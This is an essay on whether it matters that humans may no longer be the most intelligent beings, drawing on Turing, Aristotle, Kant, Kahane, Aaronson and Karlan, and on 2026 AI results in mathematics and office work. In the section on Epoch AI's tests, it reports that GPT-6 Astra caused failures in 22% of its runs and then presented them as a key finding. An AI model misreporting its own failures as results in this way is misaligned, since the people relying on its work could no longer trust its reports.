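# Does It Matter If Humans Are No Longer the Most Intelligent Beings?

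## What human cognitive dominance is and what could be lost with it

Human cognitive dominance is humans' position as the most capable thinkers they know of, together with the status and power that come from it. No other animal proves theorems or drafts laws. Many religions hold that gods or angels understand more than people do, so the idea of coming second is old, but until recently nobody had built a rival and put it to work. Artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do tasks that once required human thought, is now ending human dominance in one field after another.

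Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether it matters if humans are no longer the most intelligent beings. Some of the disagreement is about values, but a good part of it comes from the word "dominance", which covers several things that people could lose separately.

### Rank, capacity, usefulness and control

Rank is how a being compares with others in ability. The fastest runner in a village drops to second place when a faster one moves in, even though their own speed hasn't changed. Capacity is what humans can do with their own minds, regardless of what others can do. Usefulness here means doing work that meets needs that would otherwise go unmet. Control is humans' power to decide the outcomes that matter to them.

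These have gone together for so long that when someone regrets the end of human dominance, it is hard to tell which of them they have in mind. We can imagine cases in which humans would have some of them without the others.

Suppose astronomers discover wiser aliens in a galaxy so distant that a message would take millions of years to arrive. The discovery would change people's beliefs about humanity's rank but not the rank itself, because the aliens were already wiser. Surgeons would operate as well as before, their patients would still need them, and parliaments would go on passing the same laws. Anyone who thinks the news is a disaster has to think that the disaster is either being less wise than the aliens or knowing about it.

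A species can remain the most intelligent and still lose much that it had reason to keep. If there were no aliens or intelligent machines, but people stopped exercising their minds and gave up long books and difficult math, each generation would understand a little less of what its grandparents wrote. Human cognitive capacity would fall, but humans would still rank first because they would remain far ahead of chimpanzees.

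In another possible world, machines meet every need, including growing food and treating the sick, while humans keep the final say through an elected body that can overrule the machines or switch them off. The machines could do this without being more intelligent than people, if there were enough of them and each was about as able as a competent professional and much cheaper. People can still study and play music as well as they ever did, but they have lost their usefulness, because every need is met whether or not they work. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered roughly this kind of future in a 2024 talk, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*. He set aside the ways AI could go disastrously wrong and supposed that it goes right and can do just about any mental task at least as well as people. He then asked, "What are we still for?"

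Finally, suppose governments give automated systems the final say on war and public spending, and nobody can revoke it. Humans would have lost control, and again this does not require superior intelligence. A mediocre system would be enough if it had legal authority and could not be shut off. The people living under it might be more intelligent than it is, and it might depend on their work every day.

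In practice, humans could lose more than their rank as the most intelligent beings. Machines that do a job better than people may replace them, people who stop doing the job may lose the skill (deskilling), and people without the skill are badly placed to check the machine's decisions. Some writers also argue that superior intelligence tends to bring power, in which case losing the top rank would be an early warning that humans could lose control. These causal claims need evidence, because they don't follow from the meaning of "most intelligent".

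The distant aliens help sort objections to AI overtaking humanity, because one can ask whether each objection would also apply to them. Fears of unemployment or of machines turning on their makers would not. The example is less useful as evidence of how people would feel. Most people could probably accept a superior mind in another galaxy, but that may be because it is so far away. A superior mind in the next office could be harder to accept, even if it didn't threaten anyone's job.

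### Value in itself and instrumental value

Something has instrumental value if its worth lies in what it brings about, and value in itself if it has worth apart from that. A banknote has only instrumental value, which it loses where nobody accepts it. Most people want relief from pain for its own sake. Many things have both kinds of value. Friends help one another move house, for example, but most people would want friends even if they never needed such help.

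Humans' rank as the most capable thinkers could be valuable in itself or only for its benefits, which plausibly include safety from other animals and a large say in what happens on the planet. One way to tell which is to imagine getting the benefits some other way and ask whether anything worth wanting is missing. If rank is valuable only for its benefits, losing it matters only to the extent that they are lost too, and an arrangement that preserved them would fully make up for the loss. But if rank has value in itself, losing it takes away something that no arrangement can replace, even if every benefit remains.

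Two people can agree on every forecast about AI and still disagree about whether humanity has lost anything. The one who thinks being the most intelligent has no value in itself may even be the more alarmed, if they expect humans to lose control along with that rank.

The same question comes up for the other losses. Being useful earns people wages, which a government could replace with a payment, but people disagree about whether being needed is worth anything beyond the wage. Control protects people from others' bad decisions, but many adults would want to run their own lives even if someone else could run them better.

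Capacity is perhaps the most familiar case, because schools already have to deal with it. Aaronson reports that colleagues at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked why students should still learn to do things that AI can do just as well. He first answers that children still learn spelling and arithmetic because nobody has found a way to teach higher-level understanding without them, a reason that would no longer hold if someone did. He then wonders whether the fantasy stories his 11-year-old daughter enjoys writing will ever again be better than a machine's best. The comparison greatly weakens the case for her writing if the point is to add good stories to the world's supply, but it hardly matters if the point is for her to write them.

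### Where the worry comes from

People worried about machines surpassing humans before computers existed. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveler reaches a country whose people destroyed their advanced machines after a scholar convinced them that machines were developing much faster than animals or plants ever had, and would one day supplant humanity. The scholar concedes that the machines might treat people kindly, as people treat useful livestock. But he still recoils from the thought that anything could surpass his race, and no amount of comfort would answer that objection.

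Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the theoretical groundwork for digital computers, knew the novel and returned to its theme several times. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test of whether a machine could pass for a human in typed conversation. He then went through the objections he expected, including one he called "Heads in the Sand", which held that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they cannot.

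Turing wrote that most people who think about the subject like to believe that "Man" is superior to the rest of creation, though few say so openly. They would prefer him to be necessarily superior, because then he could never lose his "commanding position". Turing expected this feeling to be strong in intellectual people, who value the power of thinking more highly than others do and are more inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it. He did not think an argument based on this feeling was substantial enough to need refuting. He thought consolation would be more appropriate and suggested looking for it in the transmigration of souls.

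The joke has a sound point behind it. An outcome can be dreadful and still be likely, so the objection is worthless as an answer to whether machines can think. But it does not follow that the consequences would be fine, and Turing did not argue that they would be. The phrase "commanding position" also conflates superiority, which is a matter of rank, with command, which is a matter of control.

A year later, Turing (1951) separated the loss of rank from the loss of control in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk broadcast on the BBC's Third Programme on May 15. He asked where people would be if a machine came to think more intelligently than they do. Even if we could keep the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, he said we should, "as a species, feel greatly humbled". In this case people keep control and lose only their rank, as with the distant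 aliens, except that the superior mind is now in the laboratory. Turing compared this with the possibility that the pig or the rat might supersede us. He said hardly anyone would dispute that this could happen in theory, but people have lived beside pigs and rats for so long without seeing them grow much cleverer that they have stopped worrying about it. He thought the danger from machines was much closer, though he dated it only to "within the next millennium".

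Turing's remark predicted a feeling but did not say whether it would be justified. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, the passage comes under the heading of "irrational arguments", which are reasons people dislike the idea of a thinking machine rather than reasons to doubt it. He noted that speakers on the subject customarily offered "a grain of comfort" by naming some human characteristic that no machine could ever imitate. He offered no such comfort because he did not believe that any such limits existed.

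In another talk from about the same time, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing discussed the remaining losses. He was rather hopeful about human usefulness and capacity. He expected opposition from intellectuals afraid for their jobs, but thought they were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying and to keep their own intelligence up to the machines' standard. He also said that we would have to expect the machines to take control at some stage, and referred his audience to *Erewhon*.

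### How far dominance has gone by December 2026

Turing refused to offer the comfort that some human ability would always be beyond machines, but other people kept offering it. In a 2024 talk, Aaronson describes how they chose a new ability each time a machine mastered the last one. They considered chess the pinnacle of human strategic insight until the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, and then they called Go the deeper game. After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go, skeptics said they would take notice when a machine won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Aaronson joked in the talk that the Riemann hypothesis was still open.

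On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Knowing where those points lie helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument.

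Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) followed a day later and certified the result. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several separate programs checked the proof itself. Mathematicians have not yet worked out what new ideas the proof contains. They are also still reviewing a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, so a human may have proved the hypothesis too.

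According to Williams, a language model first solved a fairly famous problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture, exactly six months before Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In September OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. On the day of the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, also announced a stronger solution to Navier-Stokes than OpenAI's. Hardly anyone had foreseen this pace. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

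AI models seem to do less well at ordinary office work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has been testing whether models can do its own jobs, and grades them by the standard it applies to its staff. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported in November that none of six models met that standard on any task. The two in the title are the strongest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Models tended to rely on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better work by humans.

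An earlier round gives a better idea of how models fall short. It covered 11 tasks, ranging from graphic design to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leading models met 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee, but Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that this is still a failed task, because a manager would reject the work or send it back. A model that scores 65% may also be less than 65% of the way to doing the job, since the criteria it meets may be the easy ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so severely that 22% of its runs could not return one, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

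Eleven tasks from one research group are a small sample, and Epoch's staff wrote both the tasks and the standard. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a simple verdict that machines either have or have not overtaken people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, and "jagged" means that those abilities are very uneven. Williams raises the possibility that the abilities needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis do not carry over far beyond abstract domains such as mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

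Aaronson's earlier rule of thumb fits this pattern fairly well. He expected AI to match or beat the best humans within a matter of years in any contest with suitably objective rules and enough examples to learn from. He added that people might also care about things such contests don't cover. A Lean proof either passes the checker or fails, and games also have clear outcomes. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. There is no such checker for whether a research plan is good, and Hong and colleagues found the models better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that call for judgment.

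Rank is therefore less clear-cut with actual machines than with the aliens in the story, who were wiser without qualification. Machines are far ahead of nearly everyone at some kinds of thinking and behind a competent employee at others, so there is no single day on which humanity comes second. Which kinds of thinking they lead in also keeps changing. Epoch has already dropped making basic charts from its test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. The group now partly automates that step in its daily work, so it needs its staff a little less for that small job, though they can presumably still draw a chart and they still decide what the group publishes.

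## The view that human worth rests on superior intellect

Many people cite intelligence when they explain why humans matter more than other animals, so being surpassed in intelligence is different from being outrun by a cheetah. Ruse (2021), in *The Status of Humans*, points out that Christians, Darwinian biologists and existentialist philosophers all call humans superior, though for different reasons. If the reason is superior intellect, a more intelligent machine threatens humans' claim to superiority as well as their pride.

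Most of the thinkers behind this view compared humans with animals, which they believed had no reason at all. In that comparison, the beings that could reason were also the ones that reasoned best. This would no longer hold if a machine reasoned better than people, but some of the old arguments require only that humans can reason.

### Reason as the human function

Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, wanted to know what human happiness consists in. Everyone already agreed that it was the highest good, he said, but that was a platitude until someone explained what it was. His explanation goes roughly as follows:

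1. If something has a function, its good lies in performing that function well. A good lyre-player is one who plays the lyre well.
2. Humans have a function. Carpenters and tanners have one, and so do eyes, hands and feet, so it would be strange if a human being as such had none.
3. The function must be something "peculiar to man". Plants also feed and grow, and horses and oxen also perceive, which leaves the active life of the part of us that reasons.
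4. Performing any function well means performing it with the excellence, or virtue, that belongs to it.

He concludes that the human good is activity of the soul in accordance with virtue, over a complete life.

Machines pose a problem for the third step. If they can reason, then reason is no longer unique to humans, and the test that ruled out growth and perception also rules out reason. A mediocre reasoning machine would pose the same problem as a brilliant one, because the step requires humans to be the only reasoners, not merely the best.

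Aristotle probably did not mean the demand so strictly. Later in the same work he says the gods spend their time in contemplation, and Ruse quotes another passage where Aristotle says that humans alone among known living things share in the divine, or at least do so more fully. By "peculiar" he seems to mean peculiar among mortal creatures. He was also comparing kinds of life, so a machine that neither grows nor feels might not belong in the comparison.

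The other steps require only that humans have the capacity. A better lyre-player in the next town does not change what it is to play well, and perfectionists, who hold that a good life develops the capacities central to human nature, can drop the word "peculiar" and keep the rest of the argument. Aristotle also gives a reason against basing the human good on rank. He rejects honor as the highest good partly because it depends on the people who bestow it, whereas the good should be "something proper to a man and not easily taken from him". Being the most intelligent fails that test because humans could lose that rank without changing at all, if someone built a more intelligent machine.

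He would worry about people no longer thinking. He insists that the good is an activity, and remarks that someone could have virtue while asleep or inactive for a whole life. A person who lets a machine do all their reasoning is in much the same condition, whether or not the machine reasons better than they do.

### Dominion over the animals

In Genesis, God makes humans in his own image "so that they may rule over" the fish, the birds, the livestock and the wild animals. But the Bible does not put humans at the top of creation, since Psalm 8 says that God made them "a little lower than the angels" and then put everything under their feet. Medieval writers described the ranks above humans in some detail. Ruse reports that Thomas Aquinas listed nine orders of angels by their closeness to God, and that in 1305 Ramon Lull drew a ladder running from God through the angels and heaven to humans,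 and then down through beasts and plants to rocks.

Dominion therefore depended on humans' place in an order, below God and the angels and above the animals, and never required them to be the most intelligent beings. AI has no obvious place on Lull's ladder. How much that matters depends on why humans are supposed to rule. If God appointed them, a machine cannot gain that authority by being more intelligent.

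If humans rule because they are more rational than what they rule, then by the same principle anything more rational than humans should rule them. Aristotle held a view of this sort. In a passage that Ruse quotes, he infers that plants exist for the sake of animals and animals for the sake of humans, since nature makes nothing in vain. Someone who believes that the lower exists for the sake of the higher would have to accept that, if something higher appeared, humans should occupy the position of the livestock in *Erewhon*. Humans lose the most under this version of the view if they are no longer the most intelligent beings, and few people would accept it once it no longer favored them.

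A being can rank above humans without being wiser than all of them. In the Buddhist scheme that Ruse describes, gods stand one or two levels above humans. The Great Brahma, the chief god of early Buddhism, believes that he created the other beings. The Buddha, a human, shows him that he is wrong, but Brahma keeps his higher place.

### Dignity and the capacity for morality

The eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant held that anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, whereas something with dignity has no equivalent. He thought rational beings have dignity because they can give themselves moral rules, meaning that they can work out what is right and hold themselves to it, even against their own desires. He concluded that other people must treat them as ends in themselves and never merely as means.

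This argument needs a capacity, and it sets no limit on who else may have it. Kant meant his moral law to bind every rational being, human or not. He did not expect humans to be alone, either: Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, notes that Kant was willing to bet everything he had on there being intelligent life on other planets. Nor does dignity of this kind grow with cleverness. A professor has no more of it than a student who is failing the course. If a machine could bind itself by moral rules, it would have dignity too, and human dignity would be no smaller for that. (Some philosophers ask whether a far greater mind might have a higher moral status still, which is a further question.)

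AI may threaten dignity in ways that have nothing to do with rank. In *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) argue that using chatbots can violate a person's self-respect. They hold that chatbots lack the moral and rational capacities that real respect between persons requires, yet people tend to treat chatbots much as they treat other moral agents. This objection would apply equally to an unintelligent chatbot, because it depends on chatbots having less of what matters than humans do.

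### Humanity's share of what matters

Neither Kant nor Aristotle gives humans much reason to care whether they are the most intelligent beings. Kahane, an Oxford philosopher, comes closer to giving one, but he was writing about the size of the universe and the possibility of aliens, not AI.

Kahane begins with the feeling of insignificance that people get from looking at the night sky. Size doesn't seem to matter to value. Pain is equally bad whatever the size of the creature that feels it, and wherever in the universe it occurs. If human lives have value because of what they are like, no fact about galaxies can reduce that value. Many philosophers therefore call the feeling a confusion, but Kahane thinks it is about significance, which he distinguishes from value. To be significant, a thing must have or bring about enough value to make a difference, and so to deserve attention. How much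 attention it deserves depends on what else is being considered. For example, an accident that fills pages of the *Didcot Gazette* might get a footnote in a history of Oxfordshire.

Cosmic significance is the attention that something deserves when everything that exists is in view. Other minds reduce humanity's share of that attention, but empty space and dead planets don't, because almost nothing about them is valuable. Kahane argues that if Earth has the only sentient life, humanity is of "immense cosmic significance". If there are many other civilizations, its significance is "massively diluted", and it is lower still if their achievements far surpass humanity's best.

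To apply this to AI, suppose that human lives contain 90 units of value and the lives of other animals 10, so that humans account for 90% of the total. Then people build machines whose lives contain another 900 units. The total rises to 1,000, and the human share drops to 9%. Human lives still contain 90 units of value, and people's friendships and griefs matter to them as much as before.

The example also shows that dilution doesn't depend directly on intelligence. Humanity's share could shrink if there were a vast number of machines with the inner lives of mice, but a single brilliant machine that felt nothing might barely change it. Rank in intelligence matters to dilution only if greater intelligence makes a being's life more valuable. Kahane needs such a premise to put humans above other animals, since he says that humans' special significance depends on intelligence and its achievements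 having a superior kind of value. The same premise could be used to argue that more intelligent machines rank above humans.

Significance also comes from what a thing brings about. If a machine with no feelings cured cancer, it would be extremely important, and human cancer researchers would be less important. In Kahane's empty universe, the total value depends on what humans do and on what happens to them. If there were powerful machines, what happens to humans would matter as much as before, but less would depend on what humans do. But humans would have made the machines, so if the machines' lives went well, humanity would have caused more of the world's value than any other species that we know of, even though it would hold a smaller share of that value itself.

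Kahane adds that rarity can raise a thing's value. The remains of an ancient statue are worth more if few others like it survive, and human intelligence may be worth more if there is nothing else like it. This added value is probably the clearest example of something that AI would take away just by existing. But an AI that only matched human intelligence would take it away as surely as one that surpassed it, and human intelligence itself would be no worse, just as finding a second statue doesn't damage the first.

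So significance is not the same as worth, and humans can lose significance without losing any worth. In *Are we cosmically insignificant?*, the philosopher John Danaher (2013) also reads the argument as leaving intact the view that the large size of the universe does not reduce the value things have in themselves.

It is also hard to say whom the dilution would hurt. Kahane observes that each of us already shares the planet with billions of other people, so we are insignificant as individuals even if humanity is not. If a smaller share were a serious loss, every birth would harm everyone already alive, but parents do not think that having a child harms other people in this way.

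A more troubling consequence concerns human extinction, which might be the end of value in the universe if humans are its only bearers, or nearly so. Kahane says that if there are many others, it would make little difference whether humanity continued to exist. The deaths would be just as bad for those who died, but someone who thinks only about humanity's share of total value could come to regard human extinction as a minor event. People who fear that AI will make humans less significant have some reason to fear this way of thinking, particularly in anyone with power over what happens to humans.

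### Whether AI resembles Copernicus, Darwin and Freud

Sigmund Freud thought that science had wounded human pride three times. Copernicus moved the Earth from the center of the universe, Darwin placed humans among the animals, and Freud himself, by his own account, showed that the conscious mind is not master in its own house. Cambria, Mao and colleagues (2026), a group that includes the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, add AI to the list in *Artificial Intelligence as the Fourth Decentering Revolution*. They define "cognitive decentering" as the displacement of humans from the perceived apex of intelligence. Fleischhacker, Ivkić and Roithmayr had already suggested AI as a possible fourth "humiliation" in the magazine *ERCIM News*, and the comparison has since spread. In September 2026 Harvard held a panel on the "Copernican moment" of the AI age, which Boles (2026) describes in *Is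 there a philosopher in the house?*

Cambria and colleagues think AI hurts people's self-image more than the earlier discoveries did. People needed study and reflection to understand those discoveries, but they meet AI daily, in predictive text and automatic translation. AI also bears directly on intelligence, which supports people's sense of their own worth and their authority over others. But the paper's claims are more cautious than its title. Cambria and colleagues describe strong machine performance on tasks under specified conditions, not broad "cognitive superiority", and they say dignity need not rest on cognitive supremacy. They present no data of their own on how people are reacting to AI.

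The earlier cases don't fit the pattern very well. Kahane points out that the center of the universe was not a place of honor, since tradition put hell at the center of the Earth and Dante put Satan at the very middle. Some of Darwin's most committed followers still rank humans first. Ruse cites Richard Dawkins, who compares animals by how much brain they have beyond what they need to run the body. Humans score 7 and hippos 0.3, though Dawkins admits that humans may not be 23 times as clever. Edward O. Wilson, another leading Darwinian, gave humans their own "pinnacle" of social evolution. Darwin changed the story of where humans came from, but they remained the best reasoners around. That was still true after Freud, even if they often misunderstood their own motives.

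More importantly, these discoveries changed only what people believed. The Earth was no more central before Copernicus published in 1543 than it was afterward. His discovery is like the news about the wiser aliens in that way. AI changes the facts, because humans are no longer the best at some kinds of thinking that they did best in 2020.

This weakens both lessons that people draw from the comparison. Cambria and colleagues suggest that societies eventually absorb such shocks, as they did before. That is only mildly reassuring, because the earlier shocks did not bring new competition for jobs. Pessimists count the three earlier episodes as injuries, though humanity lost little in them besides some false beliefs.

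The two speakers on the Harvard panel disagreed about whether humans had a special status to lose. Jackson Kernion, who works on human feedback at Anthropic, said that the human mind does not differ in kind from that of a reptile or a monkey. If so, humans have only ever been ahead by degree, and a rival can close that gap. Ken Archer of Microsoft thought that the capacity to reason and to revise one's own assumptions does set the human mind apart.

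### The search for another human mark

The difference Kernion offered is that he is present for every moment of his life, whereas a language model starts afresh with each conversation. But he also said AI would need longer memory before it could outmatch people, and engineers may well supply it. Other writers have looked for a difference that engineering can't remove.

Stewart (2024) argues in *The human biological advantage over AI* that this advantage comes from the central nervous system. It lets humans feel pain and love, and Stewart holds that only a being that feels these things can fully understand what its actions do to others. Because sound ethics depends on that understanding, Stewart concludes that humans should keep the lead even if AI surpasses them on almost every measure. Stewart also maintains that nobody could ever manufacture or simulate a nervous system, which is a bold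 claim about all future technology. Even if it is true, cats have nervous systems too, so the argument needs language or reasoning to single out humans, and machines are catching up in those abilities.

Aaronson never wanted to frame an AI's picture, however good it was, because he knew that he could refresh the page and get a thousand others just as good. Anyone with access to a digital AI can copy it, rewind it and run it again, so in a sense it never commits itself to anything. People have one life and can't make every work they might have made, so it means something when they choose one. He expects human frailty and mortality to remain the main source of human specialness "after all the other sources have fallen".

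Unlike most proposals, this one doesn't depend on ability, so it would still hold if machines beat people at everything. But Aaronson points out that it may fail if technology for copying people advances. If all that matters about a person lies in which neurons fire and how they connect, a good enough scanner could record it and someone could make a duplicate. If what matters includes molecular detail, quantum mechanics may forbid the copy, because under the no-cloning theorem no process can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Quantum teleportation could in principle move such a state from Earth to Mars, but only by destroying the original. Nobody yet knows which of these accounts of the brain is right.

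The mark may not belong only to humans, either. Aaronson told a reader his best candidate for what has value was intelligence thoroughly mixed with physical uncopyability. He would not count an ordinary computer that took some of its input from a quantum gadget, since someone could unplug the gadget and keep nearly all the intelligence. But he also mentions Hinton's idea of running powerful AI on noisy analog hardware so that it couldn't easily copy itself, and such a machine would seem to qualify. Aaronson might not object, since he says the proposal does not rest on "arbitrary meat chauvinism".

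Being impossible to copy explains well why a person's death is final, but it is less clear that it gives anyone worth. If a laboratory secretly duplicated a woman overnight, her toothache would hurt just as much in the morning, and her dentist would have the same reason to treat it.

*Dignity as Answerability*, a 2026 paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that the project of grounding human dignity in abilities that other beings lack "has collapsed at the level of behavior", because AI now equals or exceeds people at the behavior associated with those abilities. The paper limits this claim to settings where institutions measure those abilities. The limit is necessary, because models did poorly on Epoch AI's own office work. According to the paper, people still have a self partly made up of the norms they live by, which makes them responsible for what they do.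 It also makes them rigid, and the paper says this rigidity has produced historical atrocities.

The paper then describes an arrangement in which AI carries out decisions and humans absorb the blame. Suppose a bank lets a model decide on loans but has an officer sign each decision. When a decision turns out to be unjust, the officer has to explain it. The paper concludes that dignity can no longer be superiority, only the burden of being answerable, which is "a position to occupy, not a property to claim".

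A society could presumably give that position to a machine. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a form of respect for AI that depends on its functional and social position rather than on any supposed inner state. For example, a legislature might require an AI to hold money that courts could seize when it did harm. Models can already do some of the explaining. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) challenged models' moral verdicts with adversarial questions and found the models "comfortably capable" of defending them, usually by narrowing a claim rather than abandoning it.

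The natural reply is that being answerable takes more than producing answers. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* also cites work in which the same models failed tests of coherence, so they could defend a verdict but not stick to it consistently. An answerable person has to stand by what they said yesterday and face the consequences if it was wrong. More training might well fix the inconsistency, but it is harder to say what a machine would have to lose if its owner could restore it from a backup.

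The bank officer example is open to a different doubt. If the officer can't realistically overrule the model, signing for its decision looks more like being a scapegoat than having dignity. Being answerable for a decision seems worth having only when the person could have decided otherwise, and if so, much of its value comes from control.

All these proposals face the suspicion that machines will match the next mark of humanity as they matched the last. Aaronson expressed it before his talk in *We Are the God of the Gaps (a little poem)*, which predicts that machines "will outrank us in all the ways we can be ranked" and that people will "strategically redefine" the limits of their brains as their last strengths. If people choose each new mark because machines have matched the old one, they are trying to stay ahead, and the marks they choose may have little to do with why humans matter. Psychologists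 have tested whether people redefine humanity in this way.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objected in a comment on Aaronson's talk that Aaronson was rewriting the history of how people reacted to AI milestones. Davis said that Deep Blue's victory was no great surprise, because chess programs had improved gradually, but that he remembered nobody who was unimpressed by it, and that AlphaGo's victory surprised everyone. Aaronson stood by his memory of skeptics who belittled each milestone, but conceded that they did not speak for all skeptics.

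The supposed marks of human distinctiveness that have failed so far are all things one can do better or worse. Being uncopyable and having been born to particular parents are not skills of this kind, so no amount of training will let a machine beat people at them. But these marks need a further argument to show that they matter, since fingerprints are also unique to each person and nobody bases human dignity on them. Reasoning well and treating others kindly obviously matter, but a machine might learn to do both.

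One can avoid the problem by no longer requiring that human worth rest on a trait only humans have. Kindness would still be worth having if machines could be kind. The same is true of reason in Kant's argument, and in Aristotle's if we drop his requirement that the trait be "peculiar" to humans. This answer will satisfy people who want humans to have worth, but not those who also want them to be special.

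## The view that being the most intelligent has little value in itself

In November 2019 Lee Sedol retired from professional Go at the age of 36, three years after AlphaGo beat him by four games to one. He had won 18 international competitions and 32 domestic tournaments. He told South Korea's Yonhap news agency that he would not be at the top "even if I become the number one", because "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019). He attributed his one win against AlphaGo to a probable bug in the program. He also expected to lose the first game of his upcoming match against HanDol, a South Korean program, even with a two-stone head start.

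AlphaGo had not made Lee any worse at Go. He could still beat nearly everyone alive and enter tournaments. His complaint was about losing his rank, and few real cases isolate that loss so clearly. If the complaint was justified, humans lose something of value when machines overtake them, even if their worth never depended on being superior. Several writers think it was not justified, or at least that Lee lost much less than he thought.

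### What being the greatest adds

In *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, Purdue University philosopher Brett Karlan treats Lee's remark as a claim about the value of achievement. He mentions that Lee may also have had political reasons for leaving Korean Go. The remark is therefore weak evidence of how much rank matters to people, but Karlan asks whether rank should matter.

Karlan starts from the philosopher Gwen Bradford's account of achievement. An achievement is a difficult process, competently carried out, that ends in a result. Climbing Everest is an achievement, but taking a helicopter to the summit is not. Top-level Go easily qualifies, since it takes years of training and ends in games that other players study. Karlan assumes a perfectionist explanation of why achievements are valuable in themselves: they exercise and refine capacities such as reason and the will. So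 far, the account includes no condition about how well anyone else plays.

Lee seems to add that being better than everyone else is a further achievement with its own value. Karlan calls this the "GOAT reading", for "greatest of all time". On this reading, AlphaGo has put that achievement out of human reach, and the loss is large enough to make the effort pointless.

Karlan tests this view with two imaginary cases. In the first, the universe contains only five Go players, all untalented. One of them may well be the greatest player of all time, but it is hard to believe that this is worth much. In the second, two superb players meet in a long and grueling series of games, and the same one always wins by a tiny margin. Being the greatest may add a little to the winner's achievement, but nearly all the value is in the games, which both players took part in.

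The cases are persuasive, but they vary the quality of play along with the ranking. A cleaner test changes only the ranking. Suppose the two players ranked above the world's third-best player retire. She is now first without playing any better. She can expect better invitations and more prize money, but her achievements are the same. If being first had great value in itself, she could also have created that value by persuading her rivals to quit.

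Lee's defender could point out that first place is hard to reach, and that difficulty is part of what makes an achievement valuable. But becoming the best human player is no easier than it was before AlphaGo. It may be harder, since *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) found that professionals' decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs arrived.

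A different defense is that the hope of being first keeps people going through years of training. Karlan accepts that many players might give up as Lee did, whatever philosophers tell them about value. But on this defense, being first has only instrumental value, as motivation, and something else could motivate people instead.

Karlan grants that "there is definitely some value lost" when another kind of being takes the top spot, as happened to Lee, and that a person could rationally regret it. He thinks the loss is too small to justify despair, especially when the category is as broad as "anything that can play Go". People can draw categories however they like, and almost anyone comes first in some category.

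This last point needs some qualification. "Anything that can play Go" is an odd category for a tournament, but it is the natural one for a player who wants to know how well the game can be played. Such a player has a real reason to care about being the best of all players, human or machine. But someone who mainly wants to see the best possible moves has gained from AlphaGo, because it found some that no human had found.

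Karlan's concession that being the best has a small value is even weaker for a whole species than for one champion. Lee earned his place by playing, but people did nothing to earn humanity's place as the most intelligent species; they were born into it. On Bradford's account, something that took no effort is not an achievement. If the small value that Karlan allows is the value of an achievement, most people cannot lose it because they never had it.

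### The sprinter and the fighter jet

Karlan's other reply is that AlphaGo doesn't belong in a ranking of achievers, because its play may not be an achievement at all. A fighter jet can outpace the sprinter Usain Bolt, but nobody thinks less of Bolt for it, because being the fastest human is a great achievement and a jet is the wrong kind of thing to compare him with. Karlan thinks the same holds for AlphaGo. Playing Go isn't difficult for it in any obvious sense, since it can play millions of games in the time a person needs for tens or hundreds. It also isn't clear that AlphaGo plays competently in the way an achievement requires, because on many accounts it lacks the beliefs and desires that would let it act for reasons.

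This reply works only if the machine is not an agent, a being that acts for its own reasons. *Artificial achievements* (2023) disputes that claim even for AlphaGo. It argues that the program's 2016 victory has the essential features of an achievement as Bradford defines them, and that the credit belongs directly to the system. Programs of this kind often succeed through novel and insightful processes that their designers cannot follow.

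Karlan sees no reason in principle why a machine could not be an agent. He relies on near-universal agreement that machine-learning systems "as they currently exist" lack most of what agency requires. But he was writing about programs that choose moves on a board, and the AI agents of 2026 do much more. In Epoch AI's test, GPT-6 Astra misread evidence when it mistook failures it had caused for a finding. Even this error is much closer to acting for reasons than anything a jet does.

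None of this proves that such systems have beliefs. A skeptic can say that they only produce the kind of text that people with beliefs produce. But *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) warns against judging machines more harshly than people for the same faults. Humans are also unreliable and uneven in their abilities, and they sometimes get through a task by luck or rote memory. When an AI tool does so, people tend to blame its nature. People have to argue about whether a current AI model has agency, while the jet obviously has none.

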